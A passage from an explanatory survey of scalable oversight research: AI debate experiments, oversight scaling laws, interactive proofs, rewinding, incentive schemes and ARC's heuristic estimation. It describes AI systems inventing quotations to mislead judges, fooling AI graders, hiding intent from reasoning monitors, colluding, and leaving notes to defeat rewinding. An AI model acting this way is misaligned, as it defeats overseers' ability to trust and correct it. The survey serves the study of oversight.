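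In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, her accuracy recovered to nearly the level she reached without a reply under the normal judge. This fits the theory, in which extra rounds can make up for a weak judge, and it complicates the finding that rebuttals add nothing, which came from models that had not trained on debate. But Alice's replies were poor examples of careful reasoning, with capital letters, bold type and accusations against Bob.

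The same paper compares its results with work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their model's solutions became more accurate even as its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Solutions can improve even when the judge is often misled. Suppose the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but Alice is still three times as likely to be rewarded for a correct solution as for a wrong one. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, which they think is why its developers had to limit how much it could reason.

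Models can exploit an AI judge without tricks as obvious as impersonation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models easily learned during training to fool single AI judges of school-level mathematics problems, and that they did so with ordinary wrong solutions. A developer checking transcripts for suspicious behaviour could miss these.

Researchers don't yet agree on whether the critic needs training. According to the DeepMind paper, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. But in DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid many of the problems with Bob, but the contest between two improving players would matter less than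 the theory suggests.

### How close training comes to the theory

The DeepMind experiment tests whether ordinary training can find good play, which the equilibrium theorems leave open. Training did fairly well, judged by the quality of Alice's answers. Bob's play was worse, and a side experiment indicates why. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained him with the answer key, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for moving the judge toward the truth. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. The theorems assume that a debater who is right can show it to the judge, but this was harder for Bob to learn than recognizing correct solutions.

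The judge's task was also harder than in the proved protocols, where the judge decides only whether one disputed step is correct. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even if Bob exposed a flaw in her reasoning, her answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and the researchers say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks that don't.

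Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), came closer to testing a proved protocol. They describe their work as the first complete trial of a prover-estimator game, with language models trained by reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks whose answers can be checked. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they describe the outcome as misaligned incentives. This is a serious warning for that approach, though one implementation can't show whether the protocol or the training was at fault.

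### Wider gaps in ability

In all these experiments, the judge was only moderately weaker than the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) estimates what happens with wider gaps by having many models play four games against one another. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini" trying to get past it. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. The other games are the party game Mafia, a search for hidden malicious code, and a simulation of an AI system escaping from its developers.

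The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The chance that a Guard with score E_G beats a Houdini with score E_H is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal and about a 9% chance when Houdini is 400 points ahead. They then measured how skill in each game rises with general ability, using the models' ratings on a public leaderboard for the latter. On one set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that better debaters would not cancel out the gains from better judges. On another set, ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

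Engels and colleagues used these curves to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so three links that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. More links make each step easier but create more chances to fail. With the best number of links, and a final system 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the estimated success rates were:

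| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's estimated success rate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random, and it falls further as the gap widens. The rate is far higher than in the other games, but random play almost never wins those. Engels and colleagues extrapolated these figures from fitted lines and did not observe any such chain at work.

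The models in these games were also not trained as opponents. They tried to deceive the Guard because their prompts told them to, and debaters trained against a particular judge might be much harder to resist. The debate game also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which their experiment does not cover.

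## Can proofs and incentives keep a system honest without a debate?

Debate works only if two AI systems really oppose each other, have similar abilities, and at least one of them argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* questions all three assumptions, especially the last. Researchers have therefore looked for outside checks that need no opposing debater. Some are proofs, in which a judge questions a single system in a way that is very likely to expose a false claim. Others are incentive schemes, in which developers choose rewards so that a system gets the most reward by being honest.

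### Random questions in place of an opponent

In an interactive proof, a strong but untrusted system (the prover) tries to convince a weak judge of a claim by answering questions. The judge puts random numbers into the questions, so the prover can't prepare a lie that fits all of them.

The disputed sum from earlier shows how this can replace Bob. Suppose Alice claims that 17, 8, 12 and 31 add up to 78, when the true total is 68. The judge arranges the numbers in two rows and imagines that the pattern continues.

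| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Row 1 | 12 | 31 | 43 |
| Row 6 (imagined) | −13 | 146 | 133 |

From each row to the next, the first column falls by 5 and the second rises by 23. Alice must give a formula for the total of row t. The true formula is 25 + 18t, but its values for rows 0 and 1 add up to 68, so she sends 35 + 8t, which gives 35 and 43, adding up to 78. Bob would have pointed out that 35 is wrong. Instead, the judge picks a random row from 0 to 999, say row 6. Alice's formula gives 83 for that row, but the true total is 133, so she has to defend a false claim about row 6.

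She does this with a formula for the entry in column s of that row. The correct formula is −13 + 159s, but she sends −13 + 109s because its values for columns 0 and 1 add up to 83. The judge picks column 4 at random and works out the entry from the four original numbers. The entry is 623, but Alice's formula gives 423, so she loses.

Alice escapes detection only if the judge happens to pick a number at which her formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so her chance is at most 1 in 1,000 in each round, or 2 in 1,000 overall.

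Adding up four numbers directly would be quicker, but the method saves the judge work when a short formula generates a very long list. In the satisfiability problem, saying that no setting of 100 variables meets the conditions is equivalent to saying that 2^100 terms, one for each setting, add up to zero. Once the judge has turned the conditions into algebra, as Shamir did, the proof takes 100 rounds, and the judge evaluates the formula once, at a random point. A single system can therefore prove that no setting works, but an honest prover would need about 2^100 steps to work out its answers.

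Later protocols reduced that work for many computations. *How to Avoid Debate* builds on one by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in which the honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation. The judge's work depends mainly on the length of the input and on the computation's depth, which is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

### Models that prove their own answers

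Amit and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to act as provers. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, such a self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a verifier that the answer is correct. Soundness holds for every input, so the verifier almost never accepts a false answer. Completeness holds only on average over a distribution of inputs, so the model will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer.

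A sound verifier helps users more than a high test score does. If a model is right 95% of the time, its users can't tell which answers are wrong, but a sound verifier would reject nearly all of the wrong ones. However, developers have to train the model to produce proofs, and the method works only for computations that already have an interactive proof, which leaves out questions such as whether a summary is misleading.

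Li and colleagues mention Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) as another attempt to verify that an AI system's output is correct. They place Kirchner and colleagues' (2024) work, which uses games between a prover and a verifier to make language models' output easier to follow, in a separate line of research on legibility. Legibility is a more modest goal than soundness because a clearly written solution can still be wrong, though a person is more likely to notice the error.

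### Proofs that depend on human judgment

Alice's formulas worked because the judge could compute an entry in an imaginary row, but human judgments can't be extended this way. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no efficient single-prover proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. Roughly, if a result depends on all of a million unpredictable answers, the judge has to check each one.

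*How to Avoid Debate* therefore covers only computations with some helpful structure. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The most efficient protocol for ε-robust computations has three steps.

1. Alice carries out the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, after which she can't change any entry unnoticed.
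2. She proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that a list with this fingerprint leads to her result.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If Alice's result is false, more than a fraction ε of her listed answers must be wrong. With ε = 0.1, a judge who checks 20 entries misses all the wrong ones at most about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Three independent runs bring the chance of missing them every time below 0.2%. The number of checks is the same whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion. The oracle here always answers the same question the same way, so this number isn't comparable with the millions of answers in doubly-efficient debate.

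The paper defends this requirement much as the designers of debate protocols defend stability, by pointing out that human answers contain errors. It suggests that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. But that doesn't always help. The earlier contract, for example, passes only if a rater approves all 1,000 sentences. Asking 101 people about every sentence gives 101,000 answers, and Alice can still hide one bad sentence by misreporting 51 of them, or 0.05%. The judge would then need about 4,000 random checks, more than the 1,000 needed to have one person check every sentence.

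The judge also has to know in advance that the computation is robust. In Li and colleagues' debate protocol, Bob can measure how sensitive the answers Alice has given are.

If the oracle is instead a polynomial of fairly low degree, the judge needs to ask it only one question, at a random point, much like the entry in row 6. Developers can convert a database into this form, so the method could check a claim about the contents of a large collection of documents, but nobody knows how to convert a person's judgment this way.

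### Restoring the model to an earlier state

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the fingerprint with a saved snapshot, which developers can take of an AI model but not of a person. They save it when the model has settled on its list of answers. The judge asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. The model has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

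This removes the need for cryptography, which the researchers see as an advantage in itself. They mention recent results, found by AI systems and still under review, that would undermine some common cryptographic assumptions if they hold up. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Cheating systems it withstands | Honest system's work |
|---|---|---|---|
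| Robust computation, no cryptography | d/ε, where d is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers | Any | Polynomial |
| Robust computation, with fingerprint | 1/ε | Those that can't break the cryptography | Polynomial |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | Those that can't break the cryptography | Polynomial |
| Robust computation, with rewinding | 1/ε | Those the judge can fully rewind | Proportional to the computation |

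The rewinding protocol also requires someone to process a description of the computation once, in advance.

Guan and colleagues tested it with the handwritten-digit program from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation ran this program on many random six-pixel views of one image and determined whether most of its verdicts favoured a particular digit. The largest test used 2^26 views, about 67 million. The judge checked around 80 of them, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. This took the judge about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but the prover took about 59 times as long as a direct run. Below about seven million views, the judge would have finished sooner by running the computation itself.

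The researchers measured the resources required and didn't look for robust tasks. They chose images for which the vote was already clear, with a median ε of about 0.3. They also say that soundness fails if the model can use storage that the judge doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave notes for its later runs, so the judge would have to block all such channels during questioning.

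### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

A sound proof works regardless of what the prover wants. Incentive schemes can cover tasks that have no such proof, but whether they work depends on what the system is trying to gain. Economists call the design of such schemes mechanism design.

Peer prediction is designed for cases where nobody can check the answers but several systems have related evidence. It rewards each report according to how well it predicts the other reports. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, give a numerical example that can be illustrated with two AI reviewers testing a program. Half of all programs are sound, and for these both reviewers' tests come out clean. The other half have a fault that exactly one reviewer finds, and each reviewer is equally likely to find it.

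A reviewer whose test was clean should think there is a 2/3 chance that the other's was clean too. A reviewer who found a fault knows that the other's test was clean. The developers therefore treat the report "clean" as a forecast of 2/3 that the other will say "clean", and the report "fault" as a forecast of 100%. The score is

2 × (probability the forecast gave to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities).

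| | Other says "clean" | Other says "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reviewer says "fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer whose test found no fault expects 5/9 for reporting that and 1/3 for lying. A reviewer who found a fault gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases, although nobody checks the program.

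Both reviewers may also want the program approved for reasons of their own. The scheme deducts the value of approval from their reward, so only the score matters to them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that such a scheme can produce any behaviour the systems are capable of, if systems with different aims or abilities also have different beliefs about one another. The developers may have to multiply the scores by a large number, but rewards for an AI system need not cost money.

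However, the developers must know what each possible kind of system believes and wants. The method of Qiu and colleagues (2026) requires less of this knowledge. Bergemann and colleagues report that Qiu's team used an expert model to supply the forecasts, and that training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost through deceptive fine-tuning. The scoring worked better when the participating models were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for weak supervisors.

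### Why harsher penalties can fail

Another approach is to reward one system for catching another. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the risk of being caught and the penalty. A solver gives answers, and an auditor decides which ones to send for a thorough check.

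The solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer. It receives r_A if its answer passes or goes unaudited, and r_M if an audit finds it wrong. The auditor earns r_catch for each wrong answer it catches, pays r_audit for each audit, and loses r_fp for a false alarm. When neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone,

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

share of answers audited = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

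Suppose Ω is 1, the gap between r_A and r_M is 4, and the auditor's three amounts are 10, 1 and 2. Then 75% of answers are good, and the auditor checks 25% of all answers. If the developers double the gap to 8, the harsher penalty makes auditing less worthwhile, so the auditor checks only 12.5% of answers and the share of good answers stays at 75%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 to 40 would bring that share to about 93%.

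This equilibrium is generally not stable under training, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards. An outer program tries different sets of rewards and favours those that lead to the outcomes people value most. They report 52% fewer hallucinations than their best baselines with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, and 32% fewer than with a fixed reward on a separate benchmark. When they trained a solver without an auditor, it almost always declined to answer.

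### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when a system should let a person intervene. At each step, a fixed AI model proposes an action, and a control layer around it chooses either to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the human oversees.

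Their guarantee requires the interaction to be a Markov potential game. In such a game there is a single quantity, the potential Φ, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. The human's expected reward can then be written as

Φ + U,

where U depends only on the AI system's strategy. Suppose the system stops asking in some situation and gains 2. Φ then rises by 2 as well. If U fell by 3 at the same time, the human would still lose 1, so the potential alone isn't enough. Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption about the human's incentives, based on the idea that asking has a cost. Under both conditions, any extra autonomy that benefits the system can't harm the human.

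They also prove that if both players share a reward that penalizes safety violations and interaction, there is a safe pair of strategies that needs the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without making the outcome unsafe. In a simple simulation, the system learned to ask the overseer near patches of lava, although the overseer could only pick a random action that avoided them. They also found fewer violations in tasks with software tools, but a language model played the human in those tasks.

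Few real interactions would meet these conditions by chance. Overman and Bayati answer that the conditions are specifications for whoever designs the rewards. Their model covers people who trust a system too much or can't keep up with it, but not a system that works against its overseers. The human can't override the system when it plays, so a system with a different aim could choose never to ask.

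### Systems that hide what they can do

Bergemann and colleagues develop a theory that accounts for the fact that a model can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose but can't fake one it lacks. They prove that developers lose nothing by considering only schemes in which a system reports its aims and abilities truthfully and then does as it is told. The rewards have to rule out a double deviation, in which the system pretends to be weaker than it is and then disobeys.

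Such a scheme's usefulness depends on whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned. In a simple model, developers can do as well as if they knew each system's abilities and aims, provided that more capable systems are better aligned. If more capable systems are worse aligned, asking doesn't help, and developers can do no better than to give every system the same permissions.

The theory also covers a weak, biased monitor that supervises a stronger system. Suppose the monitor's target is 0.1 above the ideal action, and the stronger system is unbiased 95% of the time but otherwise aims 0.3 too high. If the monitor can only approve or reject the system's involvement, the human's average squared error is 0.05 × 0.3², or 0.0045. If it can set the stronger system's rewards freely, it steers every action 0.1 too high, and the error rises to 0.01. Bergemann and colleagues construct a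 limited menu of rewards that eliminates the error. If the monitor misreports the stronger system's bias, the rewards lead that system to take extreme actions that are even worse by the monitor's own target. The humans need to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias, but the monitor must observe the stronger system's bias exactly.

### Do AI systems respond to rewards as the theory assumes?

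Bergemann and colleagues point out that an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains work. They describe two ways in which an AI system could come to act strategically. It might understand that it is being tested and what the result will lead to. Or training might keep removing the misbehaviour that people detect until the system misbehaves only when oversight is weak, which requires no understanding. Agarwal and colleagues likewise use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

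Some evidence supports treating models this way. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models choose more consistently between pairs of options. But developers can't identify a new model's aims just by knowing that it chooses consistently, and those aims can depend on the prompt. Bergemann and colleagues accept that their results may hold only for a given prompt.

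A system can also respond to a reward exactly as the theory predicts and still defeat the reward's purpose. Bergemann and colleagues cite work in which a model was trained against a monitor that read its written reasoning. Because the reward depended on what the monitor could see, the model learned to hide its intent from the monitor while it kept exploiting the task.

### Collusion

The two software reviewers can score higher by cooperating than by being honest. Honest reviewers score 2/3 on average. If both always say "clean", each scores 7/9, and people approve every faulty program. Either reviewer could score 1 by switching to "fault", so the agreement is unstable, but two copies of one model might keep to it.

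The scheme can also fail even if the reviewers don't collude. Suppose one reviewer always says "fault" and the other always says "clean". Switching would lower the first reviewer's score from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1, so neither has a reason to change, even though their reports contain no information. The theorem guarantees only that honesty is one of the equilibria. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to find schemes that rule out the other equilibria and could deter collusion.

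Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a solver and an auditor may collude, and give this as a reason for setting both systems' rewards together. They draw on an older idea from law enforcement of paying enforcers so well that accepting a bribe is irrational. This works only if the developers can offer more than the systems would gain by colluding. Proofs with a single prover avoid the problem, unless the prover can pass messages between its own runs.

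### Who decides what is correct?

Both kinds of check need an external standard of correctness. The solver and auditor depend on a thorough check to determine whether an audited answer was right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a debate could do this where no automatic test exists, but that would reintroduce the opponent. In the Oversight Game, the shared reward has to reflect every safety violation, including those that people wouldn't notice.

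The proofs require a full description of the computation under review. The judge knows which steps lead to the answer and lacks only the time to carry them out. Checking a system's work on a task that nobody knows how to do is still an open problem, according to *How to Avoid Debate*.

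## How can behaviour be estimated from a model's weights?

White-box methods start from a system's weights, whereas debates and interactive proofs test the system by questioning it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a model's weights to work out how it behaves on average, including on inputs that nobody has run.

A small logic circuit from Neyman's post for the Alignment Research Center shows how a reader can estimate a circuit's behaviour, and then correct the estimate, without running it. The circuit receives three random bits, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if a and b are both 1 and b and c are both 1. Each of these two conditions holds with probability 1/4. If they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. But b appears in both conditions, so the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8.

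A large network has too many connections of this kind to trace them all exactly, so an estimator has to assume that most parts are unrelated and correct that assumption where it matters.

### Estimates without proofs

Mathematicians already reason about questions they can't settle by using what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. These arguments rest on the presumption of independence. If two events have known probabilities and nothing is known about how they are related, mathematicians estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying the probabilities, and they revise the estimate if they find a connection.

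Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 that is about 1 in 85, so the hundred numbers from 10,000 to 10,100 should contain about 1.2 pairs.

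The two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with some smaller corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 1.6 pairs. There are actually four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A count that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Such an estimate can fail through bad luck or, more seriously, by missing a connection that changes the answer. For example, 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by one, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the same argument predicts infinitely many such pairs with a probability of 100%, because its probabilities account for chance but not for the risk of having overlooked something.

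The overlooked connection can be much harder to see. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts about one solution in whole numbers with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. With much more work, mathematicians showed that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. This lowers the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues consider this case unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

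A proof must rule out every possible connection, while a heuristic argument only has to account for those someone has noticed. A proof checker therefore returns "true", "false" or "no verdict", and a valid proof settles the matter. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even before it is given any arguments, and it takes a set of arguments because a later one may correct an earlier one. Heuristic arguments are also much easier to find. Christiano and colleagues guess that they could give a convincing one for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems on a Wikipedia list, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

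No one has turned this practice into a satisfactory algorithm. The estimates should at least be consistent with one another, but simple rules fail to achieve this. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. A rule that always picks the midpoint of the provable range gives each of the four combinations of A and B a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six of their basic requirements, which include respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments.

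True statements could mislead even a perfect estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the best first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which facts to reveal can usually mislead the estimator this way on purpose, much like the debater who picked true evidence about the bridge. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on who or what supplies the arguments.

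### Three conditions of one in a million

The Alignment Research Center applies the same reasoning to the average score E[C(M(x))] from the catastrophe detector described earlier. Suppose a study of the detector's weights shows that it outputs 1 only when three separate conditions all hold. Suppose also that a study of the model and its inputs shows that the three conditions are independent, and that each holds with probability 10⁻⁶. The probability of a catastrophe is then

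10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this behaviour by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If developers know the structure, they can measure each of the three conditions separately, which takes about a million samples per condition, or 3 million in all. These figures are rough because a million samples contain, on average, only one case of a one-in-a-million event. An estimate accurate to about 10% would take around 900 million samples, compared with 10²⁰ if developers didn't know the structure.

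The method saves work only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. This is a serious possibility for a deceptively aligned model, because a system working towards a catastrophe could bring about all three conditions at once. The estimator must therefore account for any mechanism in the weights that links them.

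### What "mechanistic" demands

ARC wants its estimates to be mechanistic, which roughly means deduced from the model's structure. Sampling is inductive, because it assumes that the tested inputs are typical of the rest. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) makes the same distinction between heuristic estimators and logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by relying on algorithms that have predicted well so far.

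The difference shows most clearly in a case from the Alignment Research Center. A model takes n-bit inputs, so there are 2ⁿ of them. A simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0 and reveals nothing else about its structure. An estimator then runs the model on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer

100/2ⁿ.

The estimator has 100 inputs that give 1, but no structural evidence that any other input does. For n = 20, its estimate is about 0.0001. If the model always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator must not return 1 until it has that explanation.

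Under the strict rule, a good test record counts for almost nothing until something in the model's weights explains it. This looks perverse, since anyone who saw 100 ones in a row would expect another, but a deceptively aligned model produces the same kind of record in testing.

A mechanistic estimator may still run the model, even on randomly chosen inputs. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 account gives an example using the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even and 480 odd. Sampling divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average score of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that presumes the unchecked numbers average 0 divides the surplus by 2³⁰ instead and gets about 0.00000004. The second estimate is better here because mathematicians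 have proved that the average score approaches 0 as the range of numbers grows.

ARC's researchers acknowledge that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. They use a working rule that nobody may assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule also covers single neurons, connections between neurons and any complicated object derived from the model, so that a fault can't go undetected in a component that was only sampled. It does not extend to the outside world. The only way to learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help is to look at what they ask. According to the 2026 account, this exception is safe because training may have shaped a model's weights to fool people, whereas nothing comparable has shaped the data, unless someone has poisoned it.

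### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimate could be principled and still too slow or inaccurate to use. The Alignment Research Center therefore holds its methods to a standard, the matching sampling principle, which uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The parameters (weights) of the network |
| M_θ | The network with those weights, including any catastrophe detector; it turns an n-bit input x into a number |
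| π | The advice, a formal explanation of the network's structure |
| ε | The tolerance; a smaller ε demands more accuracy and allows more time |
| G | The estimator, an algorithm that may differ between architectures |

In its first version, the principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and that all parameters θ have some advice π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that the following holds for every ε:

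1. G takes at most a constant multiple of (1/ε²) × (the time for one run of M_θ).
2. Its squared error is limited by (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here E is the average over random inputs, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance of an output from the average output. The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. Running the model on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² × Var[M_θ(x)]. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. If the model outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is about 0.005. The inputs are random bits, but M_θ can include a program that turns them into realistic text or images.

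Sampling works on any model, so it isn't obvious that deduction can match it. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC's rough answer is that a gap this large across so many inputs can't be luck, so it must have an explanation, perhaps that several gates share an input, like b in the small circuit. The advice can include this explanation, and G can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

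Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings give 1 for no deeper reason. The advice is that these ten bits matter, and G uses its allotted time to check all 1,024 settings. With time for only 512, it checks those and counts the others as half ones and half zeros. If the outputs are otherwise patternless, its expected squared error is a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. This gain is modest, which is why the general principle is only that G can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have far more structure to use.

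### Stopping the advice from giving the answer

The first version has a loophole because the advice can contain the average output itself. G can then copy that output, which is fast and perfectly accurate but explains nothing.

ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. Someone fixes the advice first and then draws c at random. G must now estimate the average over x for that particular c, and the second condition becomes

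E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The subscripts show which part of the input each average covers. If c has 100 bits, a table of answers would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the limit on the advice allows. So the advice has to help with many questions, as a description of the model's structure would. G needs to be accurate only on average over c, because some contexts could be arbitrarily hard. A context might be a complicated program for the model to run, and advice written beforehand can't explain every program.

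In this version, good advice must exist, but there may be no practical way to find it. An explanation that would take a thousand years to discover doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether a finished model is dangerous. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, while an explaining algorithm receives the same seed, follows the training as it happens and builds up the advice. The explaining algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time, and the limit on G's error now holds on average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total cost would double, which Neyman considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

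Watching the training also helps with facts that nobody could confirm from the weights alone. Suppose a developer's program tries a huge number of random weight settings and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An explaining algorithm that watched this selection can report it but can't write a short proof of it, so G has to use the report without checking it. Neyman accepts this because the accuracy guarantee already covers the whole procedure. Requiring G to verify its advice would multiply its running time by roughly the size of θ, a factor of at least a billion for a network with a billion weights. Cryptography gives another reason to watch the training, since it may be possible to scramble finished weights so thoroughly that no efficient analysis can recover their structure.

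The principle has an easier, average-case form in which the weights are random. This form requires no advice, and ARC's firmest results are for it. At the other extreme, M can be a universal computer and θ any program that halts within a million steps. An estimator for that case would prove the principle for every architecture, because a network is one kind of program.

### The no-coincidence principle

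All the versions with advice assume that when a model behaves in a way a simple estimate wouldn't predict, there is a reason short enough to write down. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, also by Neyman, traces this assumption to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimals of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Similarly, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians can explain this with a heuristic argument, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

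Mathematics contains many small coincidences with no reason behind them, which is an obvious objection to the principle. Hilton replies that their number is predictable. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more frequent than such a count predicts.

Neyman makes the idea testable by restating it for reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. Such a circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴,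 or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it, and the explanation is that the final zeros all become ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a fast verifier V, which receives a circuit and some advice π, such that

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some advice of reasonable length, and
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

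"Fast" and "reasonable" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. V is allowed to be wrong about some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs then differ in a way that matters, and the chance that the circuit has property P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V can't distinguish the circuits of this kind that have P from those that don't, so it must accept them all.

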